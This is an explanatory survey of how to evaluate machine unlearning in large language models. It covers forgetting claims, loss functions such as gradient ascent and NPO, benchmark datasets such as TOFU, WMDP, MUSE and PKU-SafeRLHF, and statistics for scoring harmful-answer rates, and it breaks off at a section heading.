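# Evaluating LLM unlearning on harmful and sensitive prompts across several forgetting datasets

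## What unlearning is and what a test of it must show

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer produces, or no longer holds, specified content, without retraining it from scratch. In a large language model (LLM), that content may be instructions for causing harm, hazardous technical knowledge, private details about a person or the text of a copyrighted book. The idea comes from privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which let people demand the deletion of their data. But deleting a record from a database does not change a model already trained on it. According to *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), early researchers wanted a model indistinguishable from one retrained without the deleted data, and some split the training data into shards so that a deletion required retraining only one part. Even partial retraining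 is too expensive for models with billions of parameters, so most developers now fine-tune the finished model instead.

Fine-tuning of this kind usually starts from a forget set, which holds text examples of what the model should forget, and a retain set, which holds examples of what it should keep. Suppose a developer has trained a model on biographies of invented authors, including Tomas Verrill, a novelist from the made-up town of Quenby who wrote *The Brass Orchard*. The forget set is twenty question-and-answer pairs about Verrill, and the retain set is the pairs about all the other authors. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built on this pattern. Because the facts are invented, the model cannot have learned them anywhere else.

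Most methods then adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ to make one sum as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; L_f(\theta) + \lambda\, L_r(\theta)$$

The forget loss $L_f$ falls as the model moves away from what it learned from the forget set. The retain loss $L_r$ falls as the model does better on the retain set, and is usually the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over that set, where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much retaining counts relative to forgetting.

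A larger $\lambda$ can improve both forgetting and general performance. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) varied the retain weight from 0 to 5 while a model forgot a tenth of the TOFU authors. General performance rose throughout, while forgetting improved up to a weight of 2 and then got worse. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while the forget loss removes particular facts, so the model still writes a fluent sentence about Verrill's home town but names the wrong town.

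### Three claims under one name

The weakest claim of unlearning is that the model stops producing the content. For example, it no longer answers "Quenby" when asked where Verrill comes from. The evidence is the model's answers to the questions in the forget set, and to rewordings and new questions of the same kind that the developer did not use in unlearning. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this level behavioural suppression and places most gradient-based methods there.

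A stronger claim is that the model no longer holds the content. Ordinary answers cannot establish this, because a model may keep a fact that it does not state. The evaluator has to search for the content with adversarial prompts, further training or an analysis of the model's internal activations. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a simple linear classifier (a probe) on the activations of an unlearned model, using half of their multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics, and tested it on the other half. The probe did only slightly better than chance, which counts against a simple linear trace of the answers in the activations. It does not exclude a trace of another form, because a negative result covers only the methods that the evaluator tried.

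The third claim is that the model behaves as if it had never trained on the forget set. Here the yardstick is a retain-only model, a reference model trained without the forget set. Training involves chance, so the formal definition compares distributions of models rather than single ones. Write $A$ for the training procedure, $D$ for the training data, $S$ for the forget set and $U$ for the unlearning method. For every set $R$ of possible models, the definition requires

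$$\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R]+\delta$$

and the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged. The smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are, the harder it is to tell the unlearned model from a retrained one.

Nobody can check this directly for a large model, so evaluators compare the two models' answers instead. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that agreement on a finite list of prompts is not enough to meet the definition. TOFU compares the models with a statistical test and uses the p-value as its "forget quality" score. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A high p-value means the test found no difference, which is more likely when the test has few questions.

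A model can satisfy one claim and fail another. If every other author in the data writes in English, a retain-only model will guess that Verrill does too, and a model that satisfies the third claim should give the same correct answer. A model that answers every question about Verrill with gibberish satisfies the first claim but fails the third, since a retain-only model would write a readable sentence naming the wrong town. Which claim matters depends on the purpose. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) treats removal and suppression as separate goals with their own drawbacks, and makes the choice between them depend on the legal or policy setting. The third claim often matters for sensitive prompts, which are requests for private, copyrighted or otherwise protected content, because someone has asked for particular data to be deleted. The first two matter more for harmful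 prompts, where a direct answer would help or encourage someone to do harm.

### Untraining and refusal

The term "unlearning" is also ambiguous about how much the model should forget. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) reserves "untraining" for undoing the effect of the examples in the forget set, so the target is $A(D\setminus S)$, as in the definition above. It uses "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that those examples represent. The target is then $A(D\setminus S^{\text{full}})$, where $S^{\text{full}}$ contains every training example of that concept or behaviour.

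Suppose the retained data includes a review of *The Brass Orchard* that mentions Quenby. A model trained without the twenty question-and-answer pairs could still learn the town from the review, so perfect untraining might change nothing. To unlearn Verrill, the developer has to match a model trained without the pairs, the review and any other text about Verrill. Tests on harmful prompts almost always have this wider aim and need unseen prompts, because a few hundred examples stand in for a kind of request that nobody can list in full.

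The distinction also determines which measurements make sense. A membership inference attack tests whether a given example was in the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues accept it as a test of untraining but reject it as a test of whether dangerous behaviour has been removed, because the attack can fail on every example in the forget set while the model still shows the same behaviour on other examples. They also cite experiments with corrupted data in which methods built for untraining failed catastrophically when the forget set contained only part of the corrupted data.

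Researchers do not yet agree on terminology. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of "machine unlearning", reserves the term for cases with a precisely specified forget set and a comparison with the retrained model. Triantafillou and colleagues call this untraining. Evaluators do better to state the reference model and how far the forgetting is meant to extend than to rely on the term.

*On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, a 2026 paper, gives different formulas for suppression and refusal training. Suppression lowers the probability of the forget text itself, while refusal training raises the probability of a set reply such as "I cannot provide information on that". Refusal training does not act directly on the link between Verrill and Quenby, so the model may decline the plain question and still pick Quenby from four options. A low harmful rate,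 the share of answers that a classifier or judge marks as harmful, therefore does not show whether the model has forgotten or is refusing. It does not support a claim of removal, though it may be enough for a developer who only wants safe answers, and *Position* grants that such policy-driven goals are practically meaningful.

### The methods that recur in the tests

Gradient ascent (GA) is ordinary training run backwards on the forget set. Its forget loss is

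$$L_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set. Minimising it pushes down the probability of "Quenby". The logarithm has no lower bound, so the loss goes on falling long after the answer has become vanishingly unlikely, and the updates do not fade. The usual failure is collapse: Zhang and colleagues watched general performance drop quickly to zero and the output turn to gibberish. Stopping early helps, but they found no discernible pattern in when to stop.

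Negative preference optimisation (NPO), their remedy, puts a floor under the loss:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The update is GA's update multiplied by a weight, $2\pi_\theta^\beta/(\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta)$, which starts at 1. With $\beta=1$, the weight falls to about 0.02 once "Quenby" is a hundred times less likely than before unlearning. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the method approaches GA. In a simplified setting, Zhang and colleagues proved that the parameters drift from their starting point linearly under GA and logarithmically under NPO.

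NPO usually fails by over-forgetting, where the model loses benign knowledge or fluency. Zhang and colleagues saw stable plateaus with NPO on TOFU, but *UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that on a different benchmark NPO did almost nothing at first, unlearned briefly and then collapsed. NPO's stability seems to depend on the data and the settings.

SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and divides by the length of the answer, $|y|$:

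$$L_{\text{SimNPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right)\right]$$

with $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, introduced it because NPO spread its effort badly. On TOFU, NPO's forget quality was 0.58 for the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 for the longer half. SimNPO still over-forgets, as the results below show.

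Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activations rather than on its answers:

$$L_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert M_\theta(x)-c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

$M_\theta(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer, $\mathbf{u}$ a fixed random vector and $c$ a scale. Text about Verrill thus produces noise inside the model, while the retain loss keeps activations on other text close to their original values. The usual failure is damage to neighbouring subjects. Li and colleagues, whom later work credits with RMU, report this damage for CUT, a variant that steers activations towards those of a "novice" instead of a random vector. CUT lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but accuracy on the exam's virology and computer security questions fell sharply.

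Training on refusals replaces the forget set's answers with a reply $r$ such as "I don't know" (IDK):

$$L_{\text{IDK}}=-\mathbb{E}\,[\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x)]$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same reply as the preferred answer and the true one as the rejected answer:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

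Models trained in either way tend to reply "I don't know" to common-sense questions as well, and they may still keep the facts they were meant to forget. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports that an existing IDK variant scored 61 for forgetting on TOFU's hardest standard task. The same variant scored more than 80 when combined with the paper's method, attention smoothing, which targets the knowledge itself.

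UNDIAL gives the model a fixed target to imitate. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the forget set, the developer takes the original model's raw scores, subtracts an amount $\gamma$ from the score of the token to forget, and converts the result into probabilities $p_{\text{adj}}$. The loss is the cross-entropy $H$ between that target and the model's own predictions, summed over the tokens:

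$$L_{\text{UNDIAL}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t H(p_{\text{adj}},\,p_\theta)\right]$$

Training converges to the target instead of moving ever further from a starting point. Higher strengths make the model less fluent. On a small model, Dong and colleagues used a strength of $\gamma=3$ to cut a measure of extractable memorised text from 0.202 to 0.111, while a score for the quality of free writing fell from 0.718 to 0.674. With $\gamma=10$, the extraction measure fell to 0.019 and the writing score to 0.450.

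The SimNPO paper compares several of these losses on a 7-billion-parameter model trained to forget 5% of the TOFU authors. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the longest common subsequence.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE-L on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Retain-only | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| GA | below 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
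| GA with retain loss | below 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| IDK | below 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Model utility is a composite score that also covers real authors and world facts, and it masks much of the damage. SimNPO's score is within 0.04 of the original model's, but the overlap between its answers and the correct ones about the other invented authors has fallen by almost half.

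### The evaluator's steps

1. Choose the datasets. They have to fit the claim and the intended reach of the forgetting. For Verrill, the evaluator sets aside unseen questions before unlearning begins. One dataset rarely covers harmful requests, hazardous knowledge and protected text together, so many evaluations use several.

2. Fix the reference models. The original model shows how much there was to forget, and the retain-only model shows where forgetting should stop. The second is cheap for Verrill, since the developer only has to repeat a short fine-tuning run without the twenty pairs. For knowledge from a model's main training, nobody can list every document that contributed, and the evaluator falls back on the original model and on chance level, which is 25% for questions with four options.

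3. Score forgetting. For Verrill this can mean word overlap with the true answers. For harmful prompts it usually means a classifier or an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers.

4. Score benign performance on ordinary requests that the model should still answer well. These should include close neighbours, here the other invented authors, as well as distant material such as arithmetic. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, found NPO and RMU about level on multiple-choice tests of general ability, with NPO far behind once the model had to write its own answers.

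5. Try to recover the content. The evaluator rewords the Verrill questions, attacks the model with adversarial prompts and trains it briefly on a few of the forgotten pairs to see whether the rest come back, an effect called relearning. Without this step only the first claim is open to support.

6. Combine the results. Xu and colleagues would have the evaluator set thresholds in advance for remaining influence, retained performance and changes to unrelated content, and require a model to meet all of them under every condition tested. A missing test leaves the claim unsupported. Under a plain average, by contrast, a model that had forgotten Verrill perfectly could make up for having garbled half of the other authors.

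## Choosing the forgetting datasets

An unlearning test supports claims only about the kind of content in its forget set. A model that has forgotten every fact about an invented novelist may still explain how to break into a computer. Researchers have built public datasets for harmful answers, hazardous knowledge, personal details and copyrighted text. These datasets differ in whether the model has learned the content before the test begins, and in the score a perfectly unlearned model would get.

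### Harmful answers and hazardous knowledge

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) provides 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-and-answer pairs. The dataset was built for safety training, and unlearning researchers later adopted it. Human annotators and an AI model together marked each pair as safe or unsafe and checked it against 19 harm categories, such as cybercrime, drugs and privacy violation. They also graded the unsafe pairs by severity. Minor harm affects individuals, who recover without outside help, while severe harm is widespread and lasting and needs a national or international response.

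The safety label applies to the whole prompt-answer pair, so a harmful prompt followed by a refusal can count as safe. A forget set should therefore contain only pairs with unsafe answers. The evaluator should also split the data by prompt rather than by pair. Each prompt has about six answers on average, so splitting the pairs at random would put many prompts in both the forget set and the test set. Holding out a whole harm category is a harder test of how far the forgetting extends, but some categories overlap. Ji and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between economic crime and white-collar crime, so unlearning one already exposes the model to much of the other.

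The natural target is a harmful rate of 0% on unseen prompts, but there is no model trained only on the retain data to confirm this. The original model must answer some of the prompts harmfully for there to be anything to forget, and a chat model with strong safety training may already refuse most of them. Language models wrote at least 78% of the prompts, and real users may phrase their requests differently.

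WMDP covers knowledge rather than requests. Li and colleagues report a total of 4,157 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which experts wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. Publishing the most dangerous facts would help attackers, so the questions cover precursors, neighbouring topics and components of those facts. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) test unlearning on two of the subjects, and list 1,273 questions on biosecurity and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Li and colleagues used chemistry only for measurement, because they doubted that unlearning it would be worth the damage to general capabilities.

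The WMDP test consists of questions, which the developer never trains on, while the forget set consists of biology papers from PubMed and security documents from GitHub. In biosecurity, however, the forget set contains the papers that the experts used to write the questions, so the test cannot show whether forgetting extends to hazardous topics outside those papers.

A model's accuracy before unlearning can be much further above the 25% chance level in one subject than in another. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that many researchers use with WMDP, scored 65.5% on biosecurity and 42.9% on cybersecurity before unlearning. Its cybersecurity score was less than half as far above chance, so a ten-point drop there removes a larger share of its above-chance accuracy.

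### Personal details and copyrighted text

TOFU holds 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 invented authors. The developer chooses 2, 10 or 20 authors for the model to forget, which makes 40, 200 or 400 questions. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) lists the other test sets as 400 questions on retained authors, 100 on real authors and 117 on world facts.

Invented facts are useful only if a model cannot guess them. In a trial with 50 invented authors, Maini and colleagues found that GPT-4, when prompted without specified attributes, gave most authors birth years between 1970 and 1980 and repeatedly used words such as "echoes" and "tides" in their book titles. For the final dataset, they fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and other attributes in advance.

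Even so, a perfectly unlearned model would not score zero for word overlap, so the right target is the retain-only model's score. In an example from Shkabrii and colleagues, an invented author's parents are a florist and a game developer, and a retain-only model guesses a doctor and a military officer. Both occupations are wrong, but the guess reproduces eleven of the correct answer's fourteen words in the same order, because those eleven words are the author's name and a stock sentence pattern.

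TOFU has no phone numbers or home addresses. *LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) includes them in a dataset of three parts: 393 short stories, 405 biographies of invented people and 589 Wikipedia biographies of real people. A language model wrote the stories and the invented biographies. Each invented person has a birthday, a phone number, an email address, a home address and a US Social Security number from a range that cannot belong to a real person. About half of the documents form the forget set. The evaluator asks the model being tested to complete passages and answer short questions.

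A model that never saw a biography should almost never produce the right phone number, but it could produce the right email address. All the addresses join the first and last name in the same way before the same domain, so a model could learn the pattern from the retained biographies and apply it to a forgotten person. An evaluator who set the target at zero correct answers would wrongly count this as a failure to forget.

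*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with 24 teams that was also based on LUME. The teams developed their methods on public forget and retain sets, then submitted code that the organisers ran on private sets. Keeping these sets private prevented teams from training a fresh model on the retain set alone and passing it off as an unlearned one. It also prevented them from tuning their settings on the final test. An evaluator can avoid the same tuning problem by choosing settings on one forget set and reporting results on another.

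*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses longer, real texts. Its News collection consists of BBC articles published after August 2023. Its Books collection has the Harry Potter novels as its forget set and articles from a fan wiki as its retain set. The paper gives the size of the novels as 1.1 million tokens in one place and 3.3 million in another. In both collections, the model has to continue passages from their openings and answer questions about the text. The retain-only models score well above zero on both tasks. The fan wiki may account for some of the Books score on questions, since it describes the same fictional world.

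Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, used facts about 200 famous people that models already know. They wrote 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 questions and 6,984 adversarial prompts, plus 11,379 items on neighbouring facts that the model should retain. They kept only questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, so an evaluator who uses another model should first check how many it can answer. In their setting, the developer receives only the person's name and the original model, and has that model write the forget set.

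Other papers use RWKU differently. *RepSelect* (2026) removes the first ten people together, with 801 passages from the benchmark as the forget set and passages about the next ten people as the retain set. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) removes one person at a time and averages the results over the first ten. Jin and colleagues found joint removal much harder than single removal, so results from the two designs are not comparable. Both designs target only ten of the 200 people in RWKU.

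The table puts the datasets side by side. Overlap scores for MUSE are ROUGE-L multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Content to forget | Size | Test item | Must the model first train on it? | Score for perfect forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmful answers | 44,600 prompts, 265,000 pairs | Open request | No | Harmful rate of 0%, with no reference model |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | 1,273 biosecurity and 1,987 cybersecurity questions | Four-option question | No | 25% accuracy |
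| TOFU | Invented authors | 4,000 pairs, of which 40, 200 or 400 to forget | Open question | Yes | Score of the retain-only model |
| MUSE News | BBC articles | 0.8 million tokens to forget, 1.6 million to retain | Passage to continue; open question | Yes | 20.8 on passages, 33.1 on questions |
| MUSE Books | Harry Potter novels | 1.1 million tokens to forget, 0.5 million to retain | Passage to continue; open question | Yes | 14.3 on passages, 28.9 on questions |
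| RWKU | Facts about famous people | 13,131 items on targets, 11,379 on neighbouring facts | Blank to fill; open question; adversarial prompt | No | Unknown; lower overlap counts as better |
| LUME | Stories, personal data, biographies | 697 documents to forget, 690 to retain | Passage to complete; short question | Yes | Near 0 on random details; 0.5 (chance) for membership inference |

### Injected or pretrained knowledge

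With TOFU, MUSE and LUME, the developer first fine-tunes a model on the content and then tries to remove that content. This makes it possible to train an exact retain-only model. For MUSE, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a base model on both the forget and retain sets, and another on the retain set alone.

This works only if the base model was not trained on the content. Lee and colleagues used Llama 2 for News because Meta released it before the BBC published the articles, and ICLM-7B for Books because its training data did not include the novels. An evaluator who substitutes a newer model may lose the exact reference, since its training data may well include news from late 2023. TOFU has been public since January 2024, so newer models may have been trained on its author profiles too. LUME's Wikipedia biographies come from data that its base models were trained on, so even a copy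 fine-tuned without them would have been exposed to them earlier.

A model can also learn the content of a forgetting dataset from related text. Ramakrishna and colleagues argue that a model may learn about Harry Potter from Wikipedia and social media without being trained on the novels, so they wrote new stories for LUME.

In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan and colleagues warn that injecting knowledge by fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also weaken general abilities such as reasoning. An evaluator who compares the unlearned model only with the base model might blame unlearning for damage that the injection caused. It is fairer to compare it with the fine-tuned model before unlearning.

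WMDP and RWKU avoid this problem because they test knowledge from pretraining, the model's main training on large amounts of text. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* applies RWKU to models as released, on the grounds that adding the facts by fine-tuning "would defeat the benchmark's intent". Pretrained knowledge is also closer to what a developer faces in practice, where one fact may come from many documents, as Jin and colleagues point out. A method that removes twenty newly learned pairs about Verrill may not remove a fact that appeared in many pretraining documents.

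Researchers disagree about how famous the target should be. Maini and colleagues question what it would mean for a model to forget a former president or a pop star, and argue that removal matters less for public figures. They expect deletion requests to concern people who appear in only a few documents, and designed TOFU to imitate that case. Jin and colleagues chose famous people for RWKU because many models contain knowledge about them and because naming a person makes it clear what should be forgotten. Success on TOFU is therefore better evidence that a method can handle deletion requests from private individuals, while success on RWKU is better evidence that it can remove knowledge spread throughout the training data.

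On WMDP, chance accuracy (25%) stands in for the score of a retain-only model. This is a stricter target than a real retain-only model's score, because a model trained without the hazardous papers might still answer some questions correctly from ordinary biology. Reaching 25% may therefore require removing legitimate knowledge too.

Scores far below chance do not show better forgetting than scores near chance. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a score of 14.2 on economics, from an auxiliary WMDP task, as the strongest forgetting among the methods compared. If that score is accuracy on four-option questions, a model that had only forgotten the subject would guess and score about 25. A much lower score suggests that the model avoids the correct option or fails to give a valid answer.

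RWKU does not even have a chance level, because its answers are free text. The evaluator can report how far the score fell from the original model's, but not how far it should have fallen. The evaluator could estimate a floor by writing similar questions about people who became known only after the model's training ended. Jin and colleagues did something similar when they compared models' memory of the famous people with their memory of recent Wikipedia pages the models had not seen.

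### Gaps in coverage

Few methods have results on all these kinds of content. Fan and colleagues tabulated twelve unlearning methods and the datasets used to test each one. Seven methods had results on WMDP, four on TOFU, three on MUSE and two on an older set of Harry Potter questions. One had results on a collection of toxic content called Circuit Breaker, and one on PKU-SafeRLHF. RWKU and LUME do not appear in the table. Seven of the twelve methods had results on only one dataset.

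Of the twelve methods in the table, only gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with a retain loss, has results on PKU-SafeRLHF, and the table lists no other dataset for it. Readers therefore cannot use the table to compare methods on PKU-SafeRLHF or to learn whether a method that removes harmful answers also removes private facts. The table cites one paper per method, so it omits many later comparisons. For example, Shkabrii and colleagues tested gradient difference on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP.

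Later work has filled some of the gaps, but mostly with the same three datasets: TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, tested their method on these three. Shkabrii and colleagues also used them and added two controlled tests, neither of which involves harmful requests. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* is an exception, adding PKU-SafeRLHF to the usual three. A method may therefore do well on "several benchmarks" without being tested on any harmful prompts.

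### Matching the datasets to the claim

An evaluator should write down the claim to be tested before choosing the data. To test the claim that a model no longer helps people do harm, the evaluator needs harmful requests, such as unseen prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. WMDP is not a substitute, because a model that guesses at random on virology questions may still write threats or explain how to commit fraud. A developer who also claims that the model has lost hazardous knowledge needs WMDP as well, because a model that refuses harmful requests may still have that knowledge.

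For sensitive prompts, the choice depends on whether the objection is to the facts or to the wording. Blanco-Justicia, Jebreel and colleagues (2024) explain in *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* that privacy protection covers personal information in any wording, while copyright protects the form of a text and not its facts. The MUSE passages therefore suit a claim that a model has unlearned copyrighted text. A high score on the MUSE questions is weak evidence against that claim, because a model that can still name Harry Potter's aunt has not necessarily infringed copyright. A claim that a model has unlearned private information should instead be tested with questions, using several wordings for each fact. LUME is the better choice for phone numbers and addresses, and TOFU for biographical facts.

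To claim that a model behaves as if it had never seen the data, the evaluator needs injected knowledge and a retain-only model. TOFU and MUSE allow this, provided that the base model does not already know the content. For a claim about a released model's existing knowledge, the evaluator needs WMDP or RWKU and has to accept a weaker reference than a retain-only model.

Some unlearning claims are too narrow for any of these datasets to test. A hospital, for example, may want its model to forget a patient's diagnosis but keep the appointment dates. Shkabrii and colleagues built a small test of this kind with 1,024 invented people, each assigned one of eight occupations and one of eight university subjects. The model has to forget some people's occupations but keep their subjects. The eight occupations are equally likely, so the target for the forgotten ones is chance level, 12.5%. An evaluator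 can make a similar dataset with little effort when the public ones do not separate the facts a model should forget from those it should keep.

For a broad claim about harmful and sensitive prompts, a reasonable minimum is PKU-SafeRLHF for requests, WMDP for knowledge, and either TOFU or LUME for personal facts, plus the MUSE passages if copyright is at issue. The evaluator then has to decide whether to run all the tests on one model. Shkabrii and colleagues used a different model for almost every dataset: a small Llama 3.2 for TOFU, Llama 2 and ICLM for MUSE, and Zephyr for WMDP. That design can show that a method works in several settings, but not that any single model has forgotten everything on the list or would still be usable if it had. A developer who wants to make that claim about a particular model has to remove all the content from it and then test it on every dataset.

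## Scoring answers to harmful requests

A harmful request has no reference answer to compare a reply with, so the evaluator has to generate the model's answer and then judge whether it is harmful, usually with a safety classifier or an LLM judge. A model that outputs only blank space has a harmful rate of zero, so the evaluator must also check that the answers are still readable text.

### The procedure

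The evaluator needs three groups of prompts: harmful prompts used in unlearning, unseen harmful prompts, and benign prompts. If the model gives harmful answers at a low rate on the first group but a high rate on the second, it has learned to avoid particular questions.

Both the original and the unlearned model then answer every prompt under the same generation settings. The forget loss cannot replace this step. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) ran gradient ascent on OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta. The loss on harmful examples had passed 60 after about 200 batches, but the model kept giving harmful answers until about 1,000 batches.

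Next, the judge marks each answer as harmful or harmless. Its input should include the prompt as well as the answer, because whether "yes, that would work" is harmful depends on the question.

For the language check, Yao and colleagues used two measures. Diversity is the share of unique tokens in an answer. Fluency is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a reference model:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

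Here $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the reference model gives to token $x_i$ after the tokens before it, and $t$ is the number of tokens. Lower perplexity usually means more natural text, but a long run of one repeated character also has low perplexity. Yao and colleagues therefore replaced the fluency score with "NM" ("not meaningful") when more than 80% of the output repeated a single character. High diversity can also mislead, since a string of random words contains few repeats. The evaluator should compare both measures with the original model's values and read a sample of the answers.

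### Gradient ascent on PKU-SafeRLHF

Yao and colleagues published their study in October 2023, and many later tests follow its design. Their forget set was the harmful question-and-answer pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, and their retain set was TruthfulQA, a collection of factual questions. They kept PKU-SafeRLHF's split into training and test data and drew 200 prompts for each of the three groups. A moderation classifier from the team that created PKU-SafeRLHF scored the answers.

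The experiments tested two versions of gradient ascent (GA). The first included a term that kept answers to benign prompts close to the original model's. The second, "mismatch", also trained the model to answer harmful prompts with unrelated text from the retain set. For comparison, each model was fine-tuned on books without unlearning. OPT-1.3B had two more comparisons, one trained to reply "I can't assist it" and one trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard form of safety training that uses good answers as well as bad ones.

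| Model and method | Harmful rate, prompts used | Harmful rate, unseen prompts | Diversity, prompts used | Fluency, prompts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, original | 47% | 53% | 0.787 | 2.655 |
| Fine-tuned on books | 34.5% | 34.5% | 0.582 | 2.687 |
| GA | 1% | 3% | 0.118 | NM |
| GA with mismatch | 6% | 7% | 0.832 | 1.509 |
| GA with set refusal | 1% | 3% | 0.864 | 1.418 |
| RLHF | 4% | 7.5% | 0.868 | 3.414 |
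| OPT-2.7B, original | 52.5% | 52.5% | 0.823 | 2.720 |
| Fine-tuned on books | 15% | 16% | 0.572 | 3.799 |
| GA | 1.5% | 4% | 0.206 | NM |
| GA with mismatch | 3% | 4% | 0.275 | NM |
| Llama 2 7B, original | 54% | 51.5% | 0.355 | 0.799 |
| Fine-tuned on books | 51% | 52.5% | 0.394 | 0.801 |
| GA | 2% | 1% | 0.953 | 1.288 |
| GA with mismatch | 1% | 3% | 0.240 | NM |

A true perplexity is never below 1, so the fluency column probably holds its logarithm.

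GA cut the harmful rate on OPT-1.3B from 47% to 1%, and from 53% to 3% on unseen prompts. Yao and colleagues conclude that the models forgot the concept of harmful behaviour and not just individual examples. But output diversity fell from 0.787 to 0.118, and they describe the outputs as mostly whitespace or nonsense. A model could limit these outputs to harmful prompts just by distinguishing PKU-SafeRLHF questions from TruthfulQA questions, which it could do by style or topic. Yao and colleagues warn that a model can learn such a shortcut when the two sets differ in format. Benign test prompts that resemble the harmful ones would reveal the shortcut.

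On Llama 2, GA raised diversity from 0.355 to 0.953. This does not necessarily mean the answers improved, because random strings score high on diversity and short answers have little room for repetition.

A harmful rate of 1% on 200 prompts means two harmful answers. The Wilson interval, which works better than the usual approximation when counts are small, gives the range of true rates compatible with that result:

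$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p=0.01$, $n=200$ and $z=1.96$, the 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 3.6%. For unseen prompts, which produced six harmful answers, it runs from 1.4% to 6.4%. The drop from about 50% is too large to be sampling error, but 200 prompts are too few to establish that the model does worse on unseen prompts than on those used in unlearning. An evaluator would need at least 381 answers, none of them harmful, to put the upper end of the interval below 1%.

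Fine-tuning on books alone, without any unlearning, cut OPT-2.7B's harmful rate from 52.5% to 15% but hardly changed Llama 2's. An evaluator who compared the unlearned OPT-2.7B only with the original model would therefore attribute the whole drop to unlearning, even though further training on harmless text can produce most of it.

Yao and colleagues also report that unlearning aligned OPT-1.3B better than RLHF in 2% of the computing time. Plain GA has a lower harmful rate than RLHF, but the RLHF model still writes varied text. The mismatch version also writes varied text, and its harmful rate is about level with RLHF's, at 6% against 4% on the prompts used and 7% against 7.5% on unseen ones. Plain GA is better compared with the set refusal, which reached the same harmful rates of 1% and 3% with a diversity of 0.864. The set refusal avoided nonsense without raising the harmful rate, and it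 required writing only one sentence.

### The same method on Harry Potter and false answers

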